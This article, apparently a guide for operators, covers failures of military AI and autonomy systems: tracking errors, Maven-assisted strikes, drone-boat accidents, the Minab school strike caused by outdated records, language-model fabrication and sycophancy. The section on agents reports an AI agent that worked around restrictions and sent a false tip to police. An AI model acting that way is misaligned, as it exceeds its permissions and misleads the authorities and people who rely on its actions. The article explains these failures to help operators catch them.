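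Suppose a van goes under a bridge and its speed is uncertain by 3 metres per second either way. After one second out of sight it could be anywhere in a 6-metre stretch, and after four seconds in a 24-metre stretch. If the road carries one vehicle every 30 metres, those stretches contain on average 0.2 and 0.8 other vehicles. So if the van stops under the bridge and another vehicle comes out at about the predicted time, the tracker is likely to attach the van's number, history and "hostile" label to the second vehicle. Video trackers that also compare appearance do better, but two white vans may look the same from 5,000 metres.

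This failure is hard to notice because the track looks unbroken on the display. The operator can watch for a sudden change in speed, size, colour or heading when the vehicle comes back into view, and for a second vehicle that appears from under the bridge with no track. The safest habit is to treat an identification as no longer valid whenever the vehicle has been out of sight or has passed close to a similar one. Someone then has to confirm again that it is the same van, if possible by rewinding the video or checking a camera on the other side of the bridge.

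### A vehicle is not yet an enemy

Before a strike, people need to know what an object is, whose it is and what its occupants are doing, and an image may not show the last two. Small Wars Journal gives the hypothetical case of a Soviet-designed T-72 tank with an allied crew, which a model labels hostile with 89% confidence because the T-72s in its training data belonged to the enemy. The model recognises the tank correctly but wrongly treats the type of vehicle as proof of its side.

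Behaviour can mislead in the same way. Just Security's *The Machine Got it Wrong?* points out that a rule marking anything that flies towards a base at more than 300 knots as a threat will also mark airliners. A system that treats people digging beside a road at night as bomb layers may also flag road crews who work then because it is cooler, and farmers who carry guns to protect livestock may be misidentified too. The article argues that in such cases the machine has not failed, since it worked as designed and only people can be wrong. That may be sound as a point about legal responsibility, but an analyst who sees an airliner marked as a threat still has a harmful output to deal with.

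The 2019 strike at Barisha in Syria shows that the two questions can have different answers. On the night of 26 October, US forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, with most of their surveillance trained on it. Drawing on Manson's book, Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. Two men, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, died, and a third, Barakat Ahmad Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat has said that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press.

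NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) describes the Pentagon's internal review, which shows how troops came to regard the van as hostile. The van approached a junction where US forces had just been fighting and turned towards the compound, with ground troops about 344 metres ahead. It drove another 165 metres before an aircraft fired warning shots 15 to 20 metres in front of it. At 15 miles an hour (6.7 metres per second), a van would reach that point in two to three seconds. The review counted the driver's failure to stop in that time, on an unlit road, as evidence of hostile intent.

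A pilot then took another explosion as a sign of weapons in the van, and forces fired again as the men fled. Reviewers could not establish what had exploded. An official withdrew an early claim that someone had fired from the van. The Pentagon maintained that the men were combatants, but NPR found no evidence for this beyond the troops' judgement in the dark. The Pentagon later opened a second review and, according to Shabibi, never released the results.

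If these accounts are right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle on the road, and people made the decisions that followed. Barisha is therefore better evidence that a correct detection can lead to deaths than that the detector was unreliable. Nobody can know whether the troops would have noticed the van without Maven, or what they would have done if it had reached them without warning.

An operator can keep the two judgements apart when passing them on. The next person can tell from "Maven shows a vehicle heading west, occupants unknown" that the occupants still have to be identified, but not from "hostile vehicle". Before treating a failure to stop as hostile intent, it also helps to ask what a frightened or confused civilian would have done in the same few seconds.

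### Somalia before and after Maven

Barisha is a single case. In November 2026 Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, and The Intercept published an analysis of a whole campaign. Maven arrived in Somalia in December 2017, and the analysis compares alleged US strikes there in the two years before and the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the counts:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
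|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled while the number of strikes more than doubled. At the earlier rate of 25 deaths in 64 strikes, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the larger number of strikes, and about 19 to more deaths per strike. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could be due to chance. The share rose from roughly 9 of 64 strikes to at least 31 of 153, and a gap of that size would occur about one time in four even if every strike carried the same independent risk throughout.

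Policy also changed in March 2017, when President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities (The Intercept, 2019). Brian Castner explained on Democracy Now! that this replaced a standard of near-certainty with the looser rules that applied in Afghanistan, Syria and Iraq. Lower-ranking commanders could now approve strikes, and the military used contractors more. These changes could increase both the number of strikes and the harm from each, with or without software. The looser rules applied for about nine months of the "before" period and all of the "after" period, so the comparison partly reflects the change in rules.

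It is also unclear how much anyone used Maven at first. Kraus says special operators in Somalia found the early software useless and disconnected it, and accepted it only later, with a contractor's help. Some strikes in the "after" column may therefore not have involved Maven, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

The counts depend on which incidents are included. According to an analysis on Hiiraan Online, Airwars uses broad criteria so that covert US strikes don't go unrecorded, but these can also attribute other forces' strikes to the United States. Airwars' archive page, *US Forces in Somalia*, lists 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007 from incidents that are better sourced or that the US has confirmed. The minimums in the November analysis add up to 104 for four years alone, more than the archive's minimum of 91 for the whole period, so that analysis probably includes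 weaker reports. US forces have confirmed only five deaths, which seems unlikely to be a full count.

The analysis does support its more modest conclusion that there is no evidence Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, although Maven's advocates say such systems do. But it can't separate Maven's effect from other causes, so it can't show whether Maven increased or reduced harm. The numbers are consistent with software that prevented some deaths per strike but helped commanders to strike more often, and also with software that made no difference. To distinguish between these possibilities, researchers would need to know which strikes used Maven and compare them with others carried out under the same rules.

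### Wrong mode, wrong objective

Autonomous vehicles can fail in all the ways described so far, and they can then act on their errors. But the best-documented US accidents of 2025 apparently had little to do with recognition. In one of them, on 23 June, a support boat was towing a Navy drone boat out of a Californian harbour when the drone boat's engine started. The drone boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

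DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* reports the Navy's preliminary finding that the drone had received an "inadvertent command". The Navy did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had caused it. Reuters, citing an unnamed person with direct knowledge, later attributed this accident and another in July to software failures combined with human error. Communication had broken down between the boats' onboard systems and third-party autonomy software.

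Whoever or whatever sent the command, the boat was in the wrong mode for a tow, because it could still respond to the throttle. Operators can recognise this problem by a mismatch between what people are doing with the vehicle and the mode it reports. They should read the mode from the vehicle's status message, since the control screen may show only the requested mode. Before anyone attaches a line or climbs aboard, a crew member should cut the propulsion with a physical switch that no message can override.

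A wrong objective is harder to notice because the vehicle reports no fault. Suppose a planner types a latitude of 34 degrees 30 minutes as 34.30 degrees instead of 34.50. The vehicle will follow its route perfectly to a point 22 kilometres from the intended one. A second person will usually catch the error before launch if they plot the route on a map from the original order, not from the typed numbers. After launch, the first clue is a heading that doesn't fit the plan.

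### Position drift

Vehicles that lose satellite navigation, for instance in a deep valley or after an antenna fails, often fall back on inertial sensors. These measure acceleration, from which the computer calculates speed and then position. Over short periods, a small constant acceleration error *b* produces a position error of about ½*bt*² after time *t*. With an error of 0.001 metres per second squared, the calculated position is off by 1.8 metres after one minute, 45 metres after five and 180 metres after ten. A ground vehicle that measures distance well but has a heading error of one degree drifts sideways by about 17 metres for every kilometre it travels.

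The position on the operator's map keeps moving smoothly as the error grows, so a drone set to stay inside a safe area can leave it while still reporting that it is inside. The operator can detect the drift when landmarks in the video don't match the map, or when the position jumps suddenly as the satellite signal returns. Since neither sign may be available, the operator should also track the time since the last good position fix against a limit agreed beforehand. With the sensor above, a crew that can tolerate an error of 45 metres has five minutes. After that, the crew should correct the position from a known landmark, widen the margin around people and no-go areas, or end the task.

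### After the link or the commands fail

A vehicle that stops receiving usable commands does whatever its designers or crew chose in advance. It may continue, wait, return home, or land or idle where it is, and any of these can be wrong. A drone that flies straight home may cross a ridge or a friendly artillery unit's line of fire. If it took off from a ship moving at 20 knots and stored the launch point as "home", the ship will be ten nautical miles from that point half an hour later.

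Automatic idling can create a hazard, even though it seems the most cautious choice. In May 2025, the US Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats that used Lattice, autonomy software from Anduril. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, leaving them stationary and a hazard to other vessels. Crews spent the night towing them in and finished at nine in the morning. In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the company corrected the software configuration immediately.

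Chomsky reports in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* that Anduril said a software fault had disabled several boats, that engineers fixed it before testing resumed, and that such exercises are the right place to find faults. This is a reasonable defence of testing, but it doesn't really answer the sailors, who were complaining about safety during the test and about guidance from the company's representatives.

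When a link fails, the screen may keep showing the last picture and the last "normal" status. A clock showing the age of the latest message is a better guide than either. The crew also needs to know which lost-link behaviour is active for this part of the mission, because a setting that suits the open sea may be dangerous in a harbour. If the crew loses contact, it should first call whoever is in the vehicle's likely path.

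### Vehicles that surprise each other

The July accident, during another Navy test off California, combined several of these problems. One drone boat stalled unexpectedly. As officials tried to fix the software, a second boat hit its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. Reuters, which obtained videos of the crash, reported that the boats were built by rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea. After the crash, the Pentagon indefinitely paused a contract with a third company, L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels. L3Harris defended the safety of its product. No full investigation is public yet, so how much each company's software contributed is unknown.

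Stopping can be a sensible response for one boat and still endanger the boat behind it. Suppose the second boat travels at 15 metres per second, takes five seconds to register that the first has stopped, and slows by 1.5 metres per second every second. It covers 75 metres before it begins to slow and another 15²/(2 × 1.5) = 75 metres while slowing. Boats 100 metres apart would collide, although each might have passed every test on its own. Testing every pair soon becomes impractical, because 30 boats form 435 pairs and different software versions add more combinations.

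Operators can space the vehicles far enough apart to avoid a collision if one stops suddenly and its messages arrive late. They can also watch for early symptoms, such as two vehicles that repeatedly give way to each other or one that keeps correcting its course when another comes near. If a boat stops without explanation, the supervisor should halt or divert those around it before anyone diagnoses the fault. That requires a single halt command that every vehicle accepts, whoever built it, and that the crew has tested with the software versions the boats are running that day.

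## Decision-support systems that pass on old data or invent facts

Suppose an analyst reads that a building is a naval headquarters, but it isn't. The software may have correctly copied a record that nobody has updated since the navy moved out, or a language model may have made the statement up, which engineers call fabrication or hallucination. Both errors look the same on the screen, and opening the underlying record is usually the quickest way to tell them apart. If the record lists a headquarters, the analyst needs to find out when anyone last saw one there. If there is no such record, or it describes something else, the model invented the headquarters, and the analyst should check every other detail in the same answer.

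The best-documented disaster involving an outdated record is the missile strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026.

### How a school stayed on the target list

The strike came on the first day of the US and Israeli air campaign against Iran, between 10.30 and 11.30 on a school morning. A UN fact-finding mission later examined satellite images, videos and the munitions. According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), the mission found that a US Tomahawk cruise missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh school and that the building was hit twice within a short time, first on the lower floor and then on the upper floor, where children had moved.

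The building had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, cites satellite images in which a wall appeared between the school and the base sometime from 2013 to 2016. A football pitch was visible from above by 2017, and the school's outer walls were pink and blue by 2018. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that anyone could also have found the school online. Nobody had disguised the change of use, so this was not a case of enemy deception.

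The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that a US intelligence analyst flagged the changes at the site in 2019. The people who prepared the strike never saw the note, and investigators said a central failure was that systems did not exchange data.

US military databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Officers at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, then created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to people briefed on the military's preliminary findings who spoke to The New York Times (2026).

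There was another chance to catch the error. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly warned users to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored the warnings for "expediency".

In September, Bloomberg reported that officials called the strike a "cascade of preventable failures". They blamed gaps in information about the site, cuts to civilian-protection staff, and too much reliance on AI. President Trump had also asked for an overwhelming air assault only days before the war, which left less time to compile targets.

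Relying too much on AI could mean assuming that the Maven Smart System would flag any outdated record. But CNN describes a platform that did issue warnings, which makes this harder to interpret. Both accounts can be true if the warnings appeared in a different program or went to people other than those counting on them. Investigators could settle this by publishing what each person saw on the screen.

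### What remains unpublished or disputed

The Pentagon has not released its investigation. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified in May that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, but the administration has not directly accepted responsibility. Trump initially blamed Iran. The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the US government did not answer the UN mission's requests for information and meetings.

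The mission concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact". This rules out the possibility that a missile aimed at the neighbouring base had gone off course. It fits the account of an outdated record, since the missile hit the coordinates it was given. The finding doesn't show that the people who chose those coordinates knew they were aiming at a school, but the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had acted recklessly and had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The strike could still be an accidental failure, in the sense that no adversary caused the error.

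How much AI was to blame is much less clear. In March, officials quoted in *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (a New York Times report reprinted by the Oman Observer) thought new technology was an unlikely cause and suspected a common human error. The sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot such as Claude apparently did not play a decisive part in choosing the target. But Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision, but this is his opinion, not an inquiry's finding.

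These statements conflict less than they seem to. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials say that AI systems in the war largely did what their makers had programmed them to do. Software that ranks a site highly because the database lists it as a naval facility is also working as programmed. To estimate how much AI contributed, investigators would have to work out whether the school would have been on the list without Maven. Officers copying coordinates by hand from the same database could easily have made the same mistake. The software may have had more effect on how many sites officers handled each day, and so on how long anyone spent looking at the school.

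The number of deaths is also uncertain, though within a fairly narrow range.

| Who counted | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian judiciary's news agency, 3 March | 150 | 120 |
| Iranian state media | 168 | most |
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 |
| UN mission | 157 | 123 |

The announcement of 3 March was inconsistent. According to Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026), the agency spoke of at least 110 schoolchildren but listed 66 boys and 54 girls, or 120 in all. Adding the 26 teachers and four parents brings the total to 150. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives the prosecutor's count and the mission's. The mission's figure is probably the best available because it is recent and doesn't simply repeat an official Iranian total, although an internet shutdown and poor cooperation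 from both governments hindered the investigators.

### Asking how old a record is

An officer who had this target on the screen could have asked when someone last observed the site. The date on a record may not show this. Suppose an analyst studied a satellite image in 2013, a clerk corrected the spelling of the town's name in 2024, and the software assembled a target file this morning. The file may carry today's date and the underlying record may be dated 2024, but the operator needs the 2013 date. If the screen does not show when someone last observed the site, the operator should treat the age of the information as unknown.

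Even a small rate of change adds up over the years. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the buildings on a list pass from military to civilian use each year. Among 1,000 records based on year-old observations, about ten would be wrong. With ten-year-old observations, the share would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, which is about 96 records. The real rate varies with the type of site. A runway rarely becomes a school, but an office block on the edge of a base can change hands in a month, so a single age limit would be too strict for some records and too lax for others. At Minab, even a generous limit of five years would have helped, because the wall had been standing for more than nine years and any image from the previous five would have shown it.

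Operators can then ask who made the observation and what that person did. "Reviewed in January" may mean that an analyst compared new images with old ones, or only that someone proofread the existing record. According to Semafor, reviewers with outdated information about Minab had little reason to doubt that the area was military unless they compared current satellite photos with older ones. A person who has already read "naval facility" may also mistake a sports pitch for part of a barracks. It helps to show a colleague the new image without the label and ask what the building is.

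The operator should then ask which component checks the age of records and what it does when it finds an old one. The answer should name a specific component, because the database may store dates without checking them, the planning software may check them only when someone first adds a site, and the display may leave them out. Staff can test this on a training copy by entering a site with a ten-year-old observation and following it through to the final screen. If no warning appears there, the unit has to assign someone to check dates.

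CNN's account suggests that a warning users can dismiss with a click is weak protection when they are in a hurry. The platform could instead block a planned strike on a fixed building until someone enters the date of a recent image and signs for it. Commanders might object that this would delay urgent strikes, which is a reasonable concern for a missile launcher about to move, but much less so for a building that has been in the same place for over a decade.

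The note from 2019 suggests that an analyst who finds that a site has changed should get the main record corrected, then open the target file as a planner would see it to check that the correction appears there. A comment in a separate system may satisfy the analyst's own office but never reach strike planners.

### Using AI to check the intelligence

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg, the software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is used for military or civilian purposes. The military has added more public information, which might show that a building is a school, for example, and tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before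 a strike. Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that commanders make the decision.

The new check is independent only if its errors have a different cause from those of the system it checks, and that depends on what data the software reads. If Maven only compares the target file with the database the file came from, the two will agree even if the data are out of date. If it compares the database with last week's satellite image or a school's website, it has a real chance of finding the error, because a clerk's failure to update a record does not affect either source.

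A software check for outdated records covers only sites with recent information. Suppose 100 records are out of date, recent images exist for 70 of the sites, and the software detects the change at 80% of those. It finds 56 outdated records and misses 44. A commander who has heard that the check "finds 80% of outdated records" would expect it to miss only 20. The software should therefore report whether, for each site, it found a conflict, compared recent information and found none, or had nothing recent to compare. If it only flags conflicts, an operator can't distinguish the last two cases. The lack of a website is also no evidence that a building is military, especially during an internet shutdown.

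An AI check may also share a weakness with the AI that proposed the target. If the same image model does both jobs and has learned to classify any walled yard beside a base as military, it will repeat that mistake when it reviews the target. Central Command could measure this by collecting sites known to have changed use, running their old records through the check, and counting how many it flags. The published accounts do not include such a figure.

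Maven also can't correct the military's authoritative databases. When it flags a site, a person has to change the record, or another planner may later use the same wrong entry. The Yeshiva World reports that some defence officials and outside experts still worry that outdated intelligence could cause deadly errors. Their worry is reasonable, because if staff relied too much on software before Minab, a new automatic check could make them rely on it more unless they know which sites the check cannot cover.

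### When a language model fills a gap

An outdated record was true once and someone can trace it, but a fabricated statement has no such history. If an analyst asks a language model who commands a certain battalion and the model has no reliable information, the most likely next words may still be a rank and a name, because most answers to such questions take that form. The model produces an invented name by the same process as a correct one.

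Many systems reduce this problem by searching a store of documents and adding the passages they find to the model's input. The model can still misreport those passages or add details that aren't in them. If a report describes "several vehicles near the bridge", the model may summarise this as "six vehicles".

Real intelligence is detailed in some places and has gaps in others, so an answer that is equally precise throughout is suspicious, especially on a subject with few reports. The analyst should check each important name, number and coordinate against the source passage. Asking the model whether it is sure is a poor substitute, because its reply comes from the same process as the original answer. A unit can also test the model with questions that its documents can't answer, such as the name of a commander whom no report mentions, and count how often the model invents an answer instead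 of replying that the documents don't give one.

### What a summary leaves out

A summary can leave out an important fact even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose a ten-page report on a naval base contains one line in which a shopkeeper mentions children going in through the side gate. A model asked to summarise the base's military role may well drop that line, since it has little to do with the question. The summary would still look complete to the reader.

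The risk grows when summaries are based on other summaries. If each of three stages has an 80% chance of keeping a caveat, the caveat has a 51% chance (0.8³) of reaching the commander.

A summary doesn't show what it has left out, so the operator has to check the source reports against a fixed list of questions. For a building, these would include whether any report mentions children, patients, worshippers or a change of owner. An ordinary word search for "school", "pupils" and the local equivalents helps because it fails for different reasons from a language model. It will miss a report that only describes small figures with backpacks, but it won't drop a sentence for being off topic. The unit can also require every summary to include a section on evidence that the site is not a military target, and search the source reports when that section is empty.

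### Different answers to the same question

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the software usually picks among them partly at random. One early choice can change the rest of the answer. If the model gives "six vehicles" a 60% probability and "nine vehicles" 40%, two analysts who ask the same question will get different numbers 48% of the time. Each analyst sees only one fluent answer and has no reason to suspect that another exists. The contradiction may go unnoticed until headquarters receives both reports.

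Asking the same question again in a fresh session is a quick way to expose a guess. If the model is inventing a date and ten dates are equally likely, it will give the same one three times running in only 1% of cases. But repetition rarely exposes an error that the model makes consistently. A model that gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time will give it three times running in 86% of cases. Differing answers are therefore a good reason for distrust, but matching answers are only weak evidence that the model is right. Engineers can also set the software to always pick the most probable word. This removes most of the variation that would warn the operator, but the most probable word is no more likely to be correct than before.

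### Agreement with the user

Developers train language models partly on human ratings, and people tend to rate answers more highly when they agree with them. A model can therefore learn to agree with the view expressed in a question, which researchers call sycophancy. The prompt "Explain why this compound is a valid military target" assumes that the compound is a valid target, so the model may list supporting evidence and omit contrary evidence, such as the presence of a school. An officer under pressure to fill a target list is likely to phrase requests this way.

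The simplest test is to ask the model for evidence that the compound is military in one session and for evidence that it is civilian in another. If it confidently reaches opposite conclusions from the same documents, neither conclusion is very reliable, though the facts it lists may still be useful once someone has checked them. For routine work, it is better to ask, "What is this building used for, and when did anyone last observe that use?" The analyst should also avoid telling the model what the commander hopes to hear.

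### Sources that disappear or multiply

A model that merges several reports may attribute a statement to the wrong report or to none. It may also make one source look like several, which is more dangerous. For example, if an agency lists a building as a headquarters in 2013, a second office repeats this in 2018, and a third quotes the second in 2023, a language model may write that "three reports, the latest from 2023, identify the site as a headquarters". The model has invented nothing, but all three reports rest on one observation from 2013.

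Reports that share an unusual phrase or a misspelled street name probably have a common origin, as do reports whose references lead only to other reports. The analyst should follow each reference back to the original observation, whether it came from a person, an image or an intercepted message, and count the observations instead of the reports. If the system can't show the full chain of references, the analyst should count all the reports as one source of unknown age.

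### Agents that go beyond their instructions

An agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a series of steps, such as searching a database, filling in a form and sending a message. A false sentence in a chat window does no harm until a person believes it, but an agent can send that sentence to someone else or write it into a record. It can also take steps that nobody requested because they help complete the task.

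The clearest recent evidence comes from civilian use. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies, during tests and internal work. When Claude met a restriction, it mostly worked around it when it should have stopped. In one case a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal, but it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

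These incidents can't show how often a military agent would do the same, because the tasks, tools and permissions differ. For anyone who keeps intelligence records, the delay is more worrying. Two months passed before the false tip was discovered and the police heard about it, even though it came from a company that studies such behaviour. In that time, a false entry in a target database could reach many planners.

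An operator can check the log for actions that don't follow from the order, such as an agent writing to a database when its task was only to read, or trying a second route after being denied access through the first. It is safer still to make such actions impossible, for example by giving the agent an account that has no permission to change records rather than just instructing it not to change them. The agent should need a named person's approval to message another unit or to create or change a record, and the log should be stored where the agent can't edit it.

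Maven's inability to correct outdated entries in the authoritative databases is partly an advantage, because the same restriction prevents it from adding invented ones. The military could keep this protection and still correct records faster if the software drafted each correction with a supporting image, and an analyst had to accept or reject the draft before anyone could use the site as a target.

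## Recognising a failure while it is happening

The signs described so far each point to a particular failure. During an operation nobody knows which failure is coming, so the operator needs a routine that works for all of them. Five questions cover most of the ground, in this order:

1. Are the sensors and data links working?
2. Is the input inside the operating envelope?
3. Is the output stable and plausible?
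4. Does an independent source agree?
5. Has the rate of alerts changed?

An operator can answer the first two questions before any alert appears, and a bad answer to either makes the other answers less reliable. For example, if a data link has failed, two screens that both depend on it will still agree. To answer the third, the operator has to look at the alert and the few seconds before it. The fourth usually requires a radio call or a second sensor, so whether the operator can answer it depends on the time available. The fifth requires a record of past alerts, so it is more useful for finding a fault that has lasted an hour than for preventing a mistake in the first decision.

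### Sensors, conditions and outputs

A green status light often means only that a component has power and responds to messages. A better test is to check whether the system correctly identifies something the crew already knows. If an air-defence crew has just spoken to a friendly pilot by radio, that aircraft should appear on the display as friendly. If it appears as unknown, something between the aircraft and the display has failed. A drone crew can run the same test by pointing the camera at one of its own trucks. Crews should repeat the test after every restart, because a restart can clear a symptom without fixing its cause.

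Operators can check some limits of the operating envelope, such as altitude or time of day, on an instrument, but other conditions change without anyone noticing. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study of how the US Air Force tests AI, gives examples of slow distribution shift, including dirt on a sensor and changes in the landscape. An update to a sensor's software can also cause a shift. A detector may also fail on an image that looks fine to the analyst because the image contains noise too faint for a person to see.

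Operators can detect slow changes by regularly testing the system against a fixed reference. Suppose a crew films the same parked truck from the same distance every Monday, and over four weeks the detector's score falls from 0.93 to 0.90, 0.86 and then 0.81. No single drop would attract attention, but the steady decline is a good reason to clean the lens and ask whether anyone has changed the software.

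Simple physics catches some errors in a system's output. If a track moves 3 kilometres between two radar updates four seconds apart, the object would have to be travelling at 750 metres per second, more than twice the speed of sound. If the display labels it an airliner, the tracker has probably joined two different objects. Checking for plausibility works less well when the error matches what the crew expects, because a false report of another missile will seem plausible to a crew that has spent the evening shooting missiles down.

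### Software that flags unfamiliar inputs

Before an image classifier picks a label, it converts the picture into a long list of numbers that describe its features. Engineers can store these lists for the training images. A monitor then measures the distance between each new image's list and the closest stored lists, and flags the image if that distance exceeds a threshold. Simpler monitors flag an image only when the classifier's top score is low, so they miss confident errors like those of the Air Force model.

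As with a detector, the choice of threshold trades misses against nuisance alarms. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 frames are unlike anything in the training data. A low threshold might catch 90% of them and also flag 10% of the familiar frames, while a high one catches 60% and flags 2%:

| Threshold | Unfamiliar frames flagged (of 20) | Familiar frames flagged (of 980) | Share of flags that are right |
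|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| High | 12 | 20 | 38% |

With the low threshold, about five in six flags are nuisance alarms, and operators may soon ignore every flag. The high threshold raises fewer flags but misses 8 of the 20 unfamiliar frames.

The choice of threshold matters less when the whole scene changes. If a drone flies from farmland into jungle and nearly every frame becomes unfamiliar, the share of flagged frames jumps from 12% to 90% with the low threshold and from 3% to 60% with the high one. Operators would easily notice either jump if the display showed the share of flagged frames over the last minute or so, so a high threshold is good enough for detecting new terrain. It is less useful for detecting a single strange vehicle on familiar ground.

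A monitor of this kind also shares the classifier's blind spots, because it uses the same features. If those features hardly distinguish a combine harvester from a tank, the harvester's feature values will be close to those of tanks, and the monitor will not flag it.

The National Academies committee concluded in 2023 that AI models cannot reliably detect unfamiliar data. Newer monitors may do better, but a detection rate is of little use to a crew that doesn't know which images the testers used. For example, a monitor that can distinguish tanks from cats may still fail to distinguish tanks from harvesters. For a related problem, hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model, the committee advises making the model fail on purpose and checking whether the monitor detects it. A unit can do something similar by running the monitor on saved clips of the detector's mistakes and counting how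 many it flags.

### What an alert is worth

Even a detector that performs exactly as it did in tests can produce mostly false alarms. This depends on the base rate, the share of real targets among everything the system examines. Suppose a detector finds 90% of real targets, wrongly reports 5% of everything else, and examines 1,000 objects:

| | 10 real targets | 200 real targets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 9 | 180 |
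| False alarms | 49.5 | 40 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 15% | 82% |
| Real targets among objects with no alert | 1 in 940 | 1 in 39 |

The detector is the same in both columns. A crew that moves from a busy front to a quiet rear area will find that most of its alerts are false alarms, although nothing has broken. Moving the other way is dangerous because, where targets are common, an object without an alert is much more likely to be a target that the detector missed.

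Operators seldom know the base rate, but they can estimate how likely an alert is to be right by keeping a tally of past alerts. If only 3 of the last 20 were right, the next one is probably false, unless something distinguishes it from the others.

### When a second source counts

If a second sensor of equal quality also reports a target, and its errors are independent of the first sensor's, the probability that the target is real rises from the 15% in the table to about 77%. Before any alert, the odds that an object is a target are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. A real target is 0.90/0.05 = 18 times as likely as anything else to set off an alert, so the first alert raises the odds to 18 to 99 (15%), and the second multiplies them by 18 again, to 324 to 99 (77%).

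If the second sensor makes the same mistakes for the same reasons, the share of alerts that are right stays near 15%. Most real pairs of sensors fall between this case and full independence. If the second sensor repeats half of the first one's false alarms, for example, about 25 false alarms remain, along with 8 confirmed targets. Only about a quarter of the double alerts are then right.

A crew that waits for both sensors to agree will miss more targets. If each sensor independently finds 90% of targets, both will find only 81%, so the crew would miss about two targets in ten instead of one.

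An operator can judge whether two reports are independent by tracing each to its source and looking for anything they share, such as a camera, a model, a database or bad weather. A radar and a camera are more independent than two cameras feeding the same model, though the radar and camera reports may still reach the screen through the same computer.

Disagreement between sensors is also informative. With the figures above, a working second sensor that detects nothing lowers the chance of a target from 15% to about 2%. But a sensor with a broken cable also detects nothing, so the state of the equipment comes first on the list.

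### When the number of alerts changes

Suppose a detector watching a road normally gives five alerts an hour, at random times. By the Poisson formula, the chance of exactly *k* alerts in an hour is 5ᵏ × *e*⁻⁵ / *k*!. The chance of 12 or more is 0.55%, so an hour like that happens by chance about once in 180 hours. An hour with no alerts happens by chance about once in 150. Either should make the crew look for a fault.

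Operators can't tell from the count alone whether the system is faulty or traffic on the road has really changed. Twelve alerts may come from a smeared lens or from a convoy of twelve trucks. Convoys also break the formula's assumption that vehicles arrive independently, so real bursts are more common than it predicts. Checking three or four alerts against the raw video will usually show which it is. A lack of alerts is harder to investigate because there are none to check, so someone has to watch the road or drive a known vehicle along it.

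A headquarters with many feeds needs a higher limit. Twenty feeds running day and night add up to 480 hours of watching a day, in which chance alone would produce two or three of these bursts. Raising the limit from 12 alerts to 15 cuts this to about one every nine days, but smaller faults will then go unnoticed for longer.

The normal rate has to come from a time when the system was working, because a crew that compares each week only with the week before can get used to almost any fault.

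### The USS Gettysburg shootdown

Late on 21 December 2024 (UTC), the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg fired missiles at two Navy F/A-18 fighters preparing to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The second missed the other jet by one or two plane lengths. The Navy released a heavily redacted investigation in December 2025. The systems involved used conventional automation rather than learned models.

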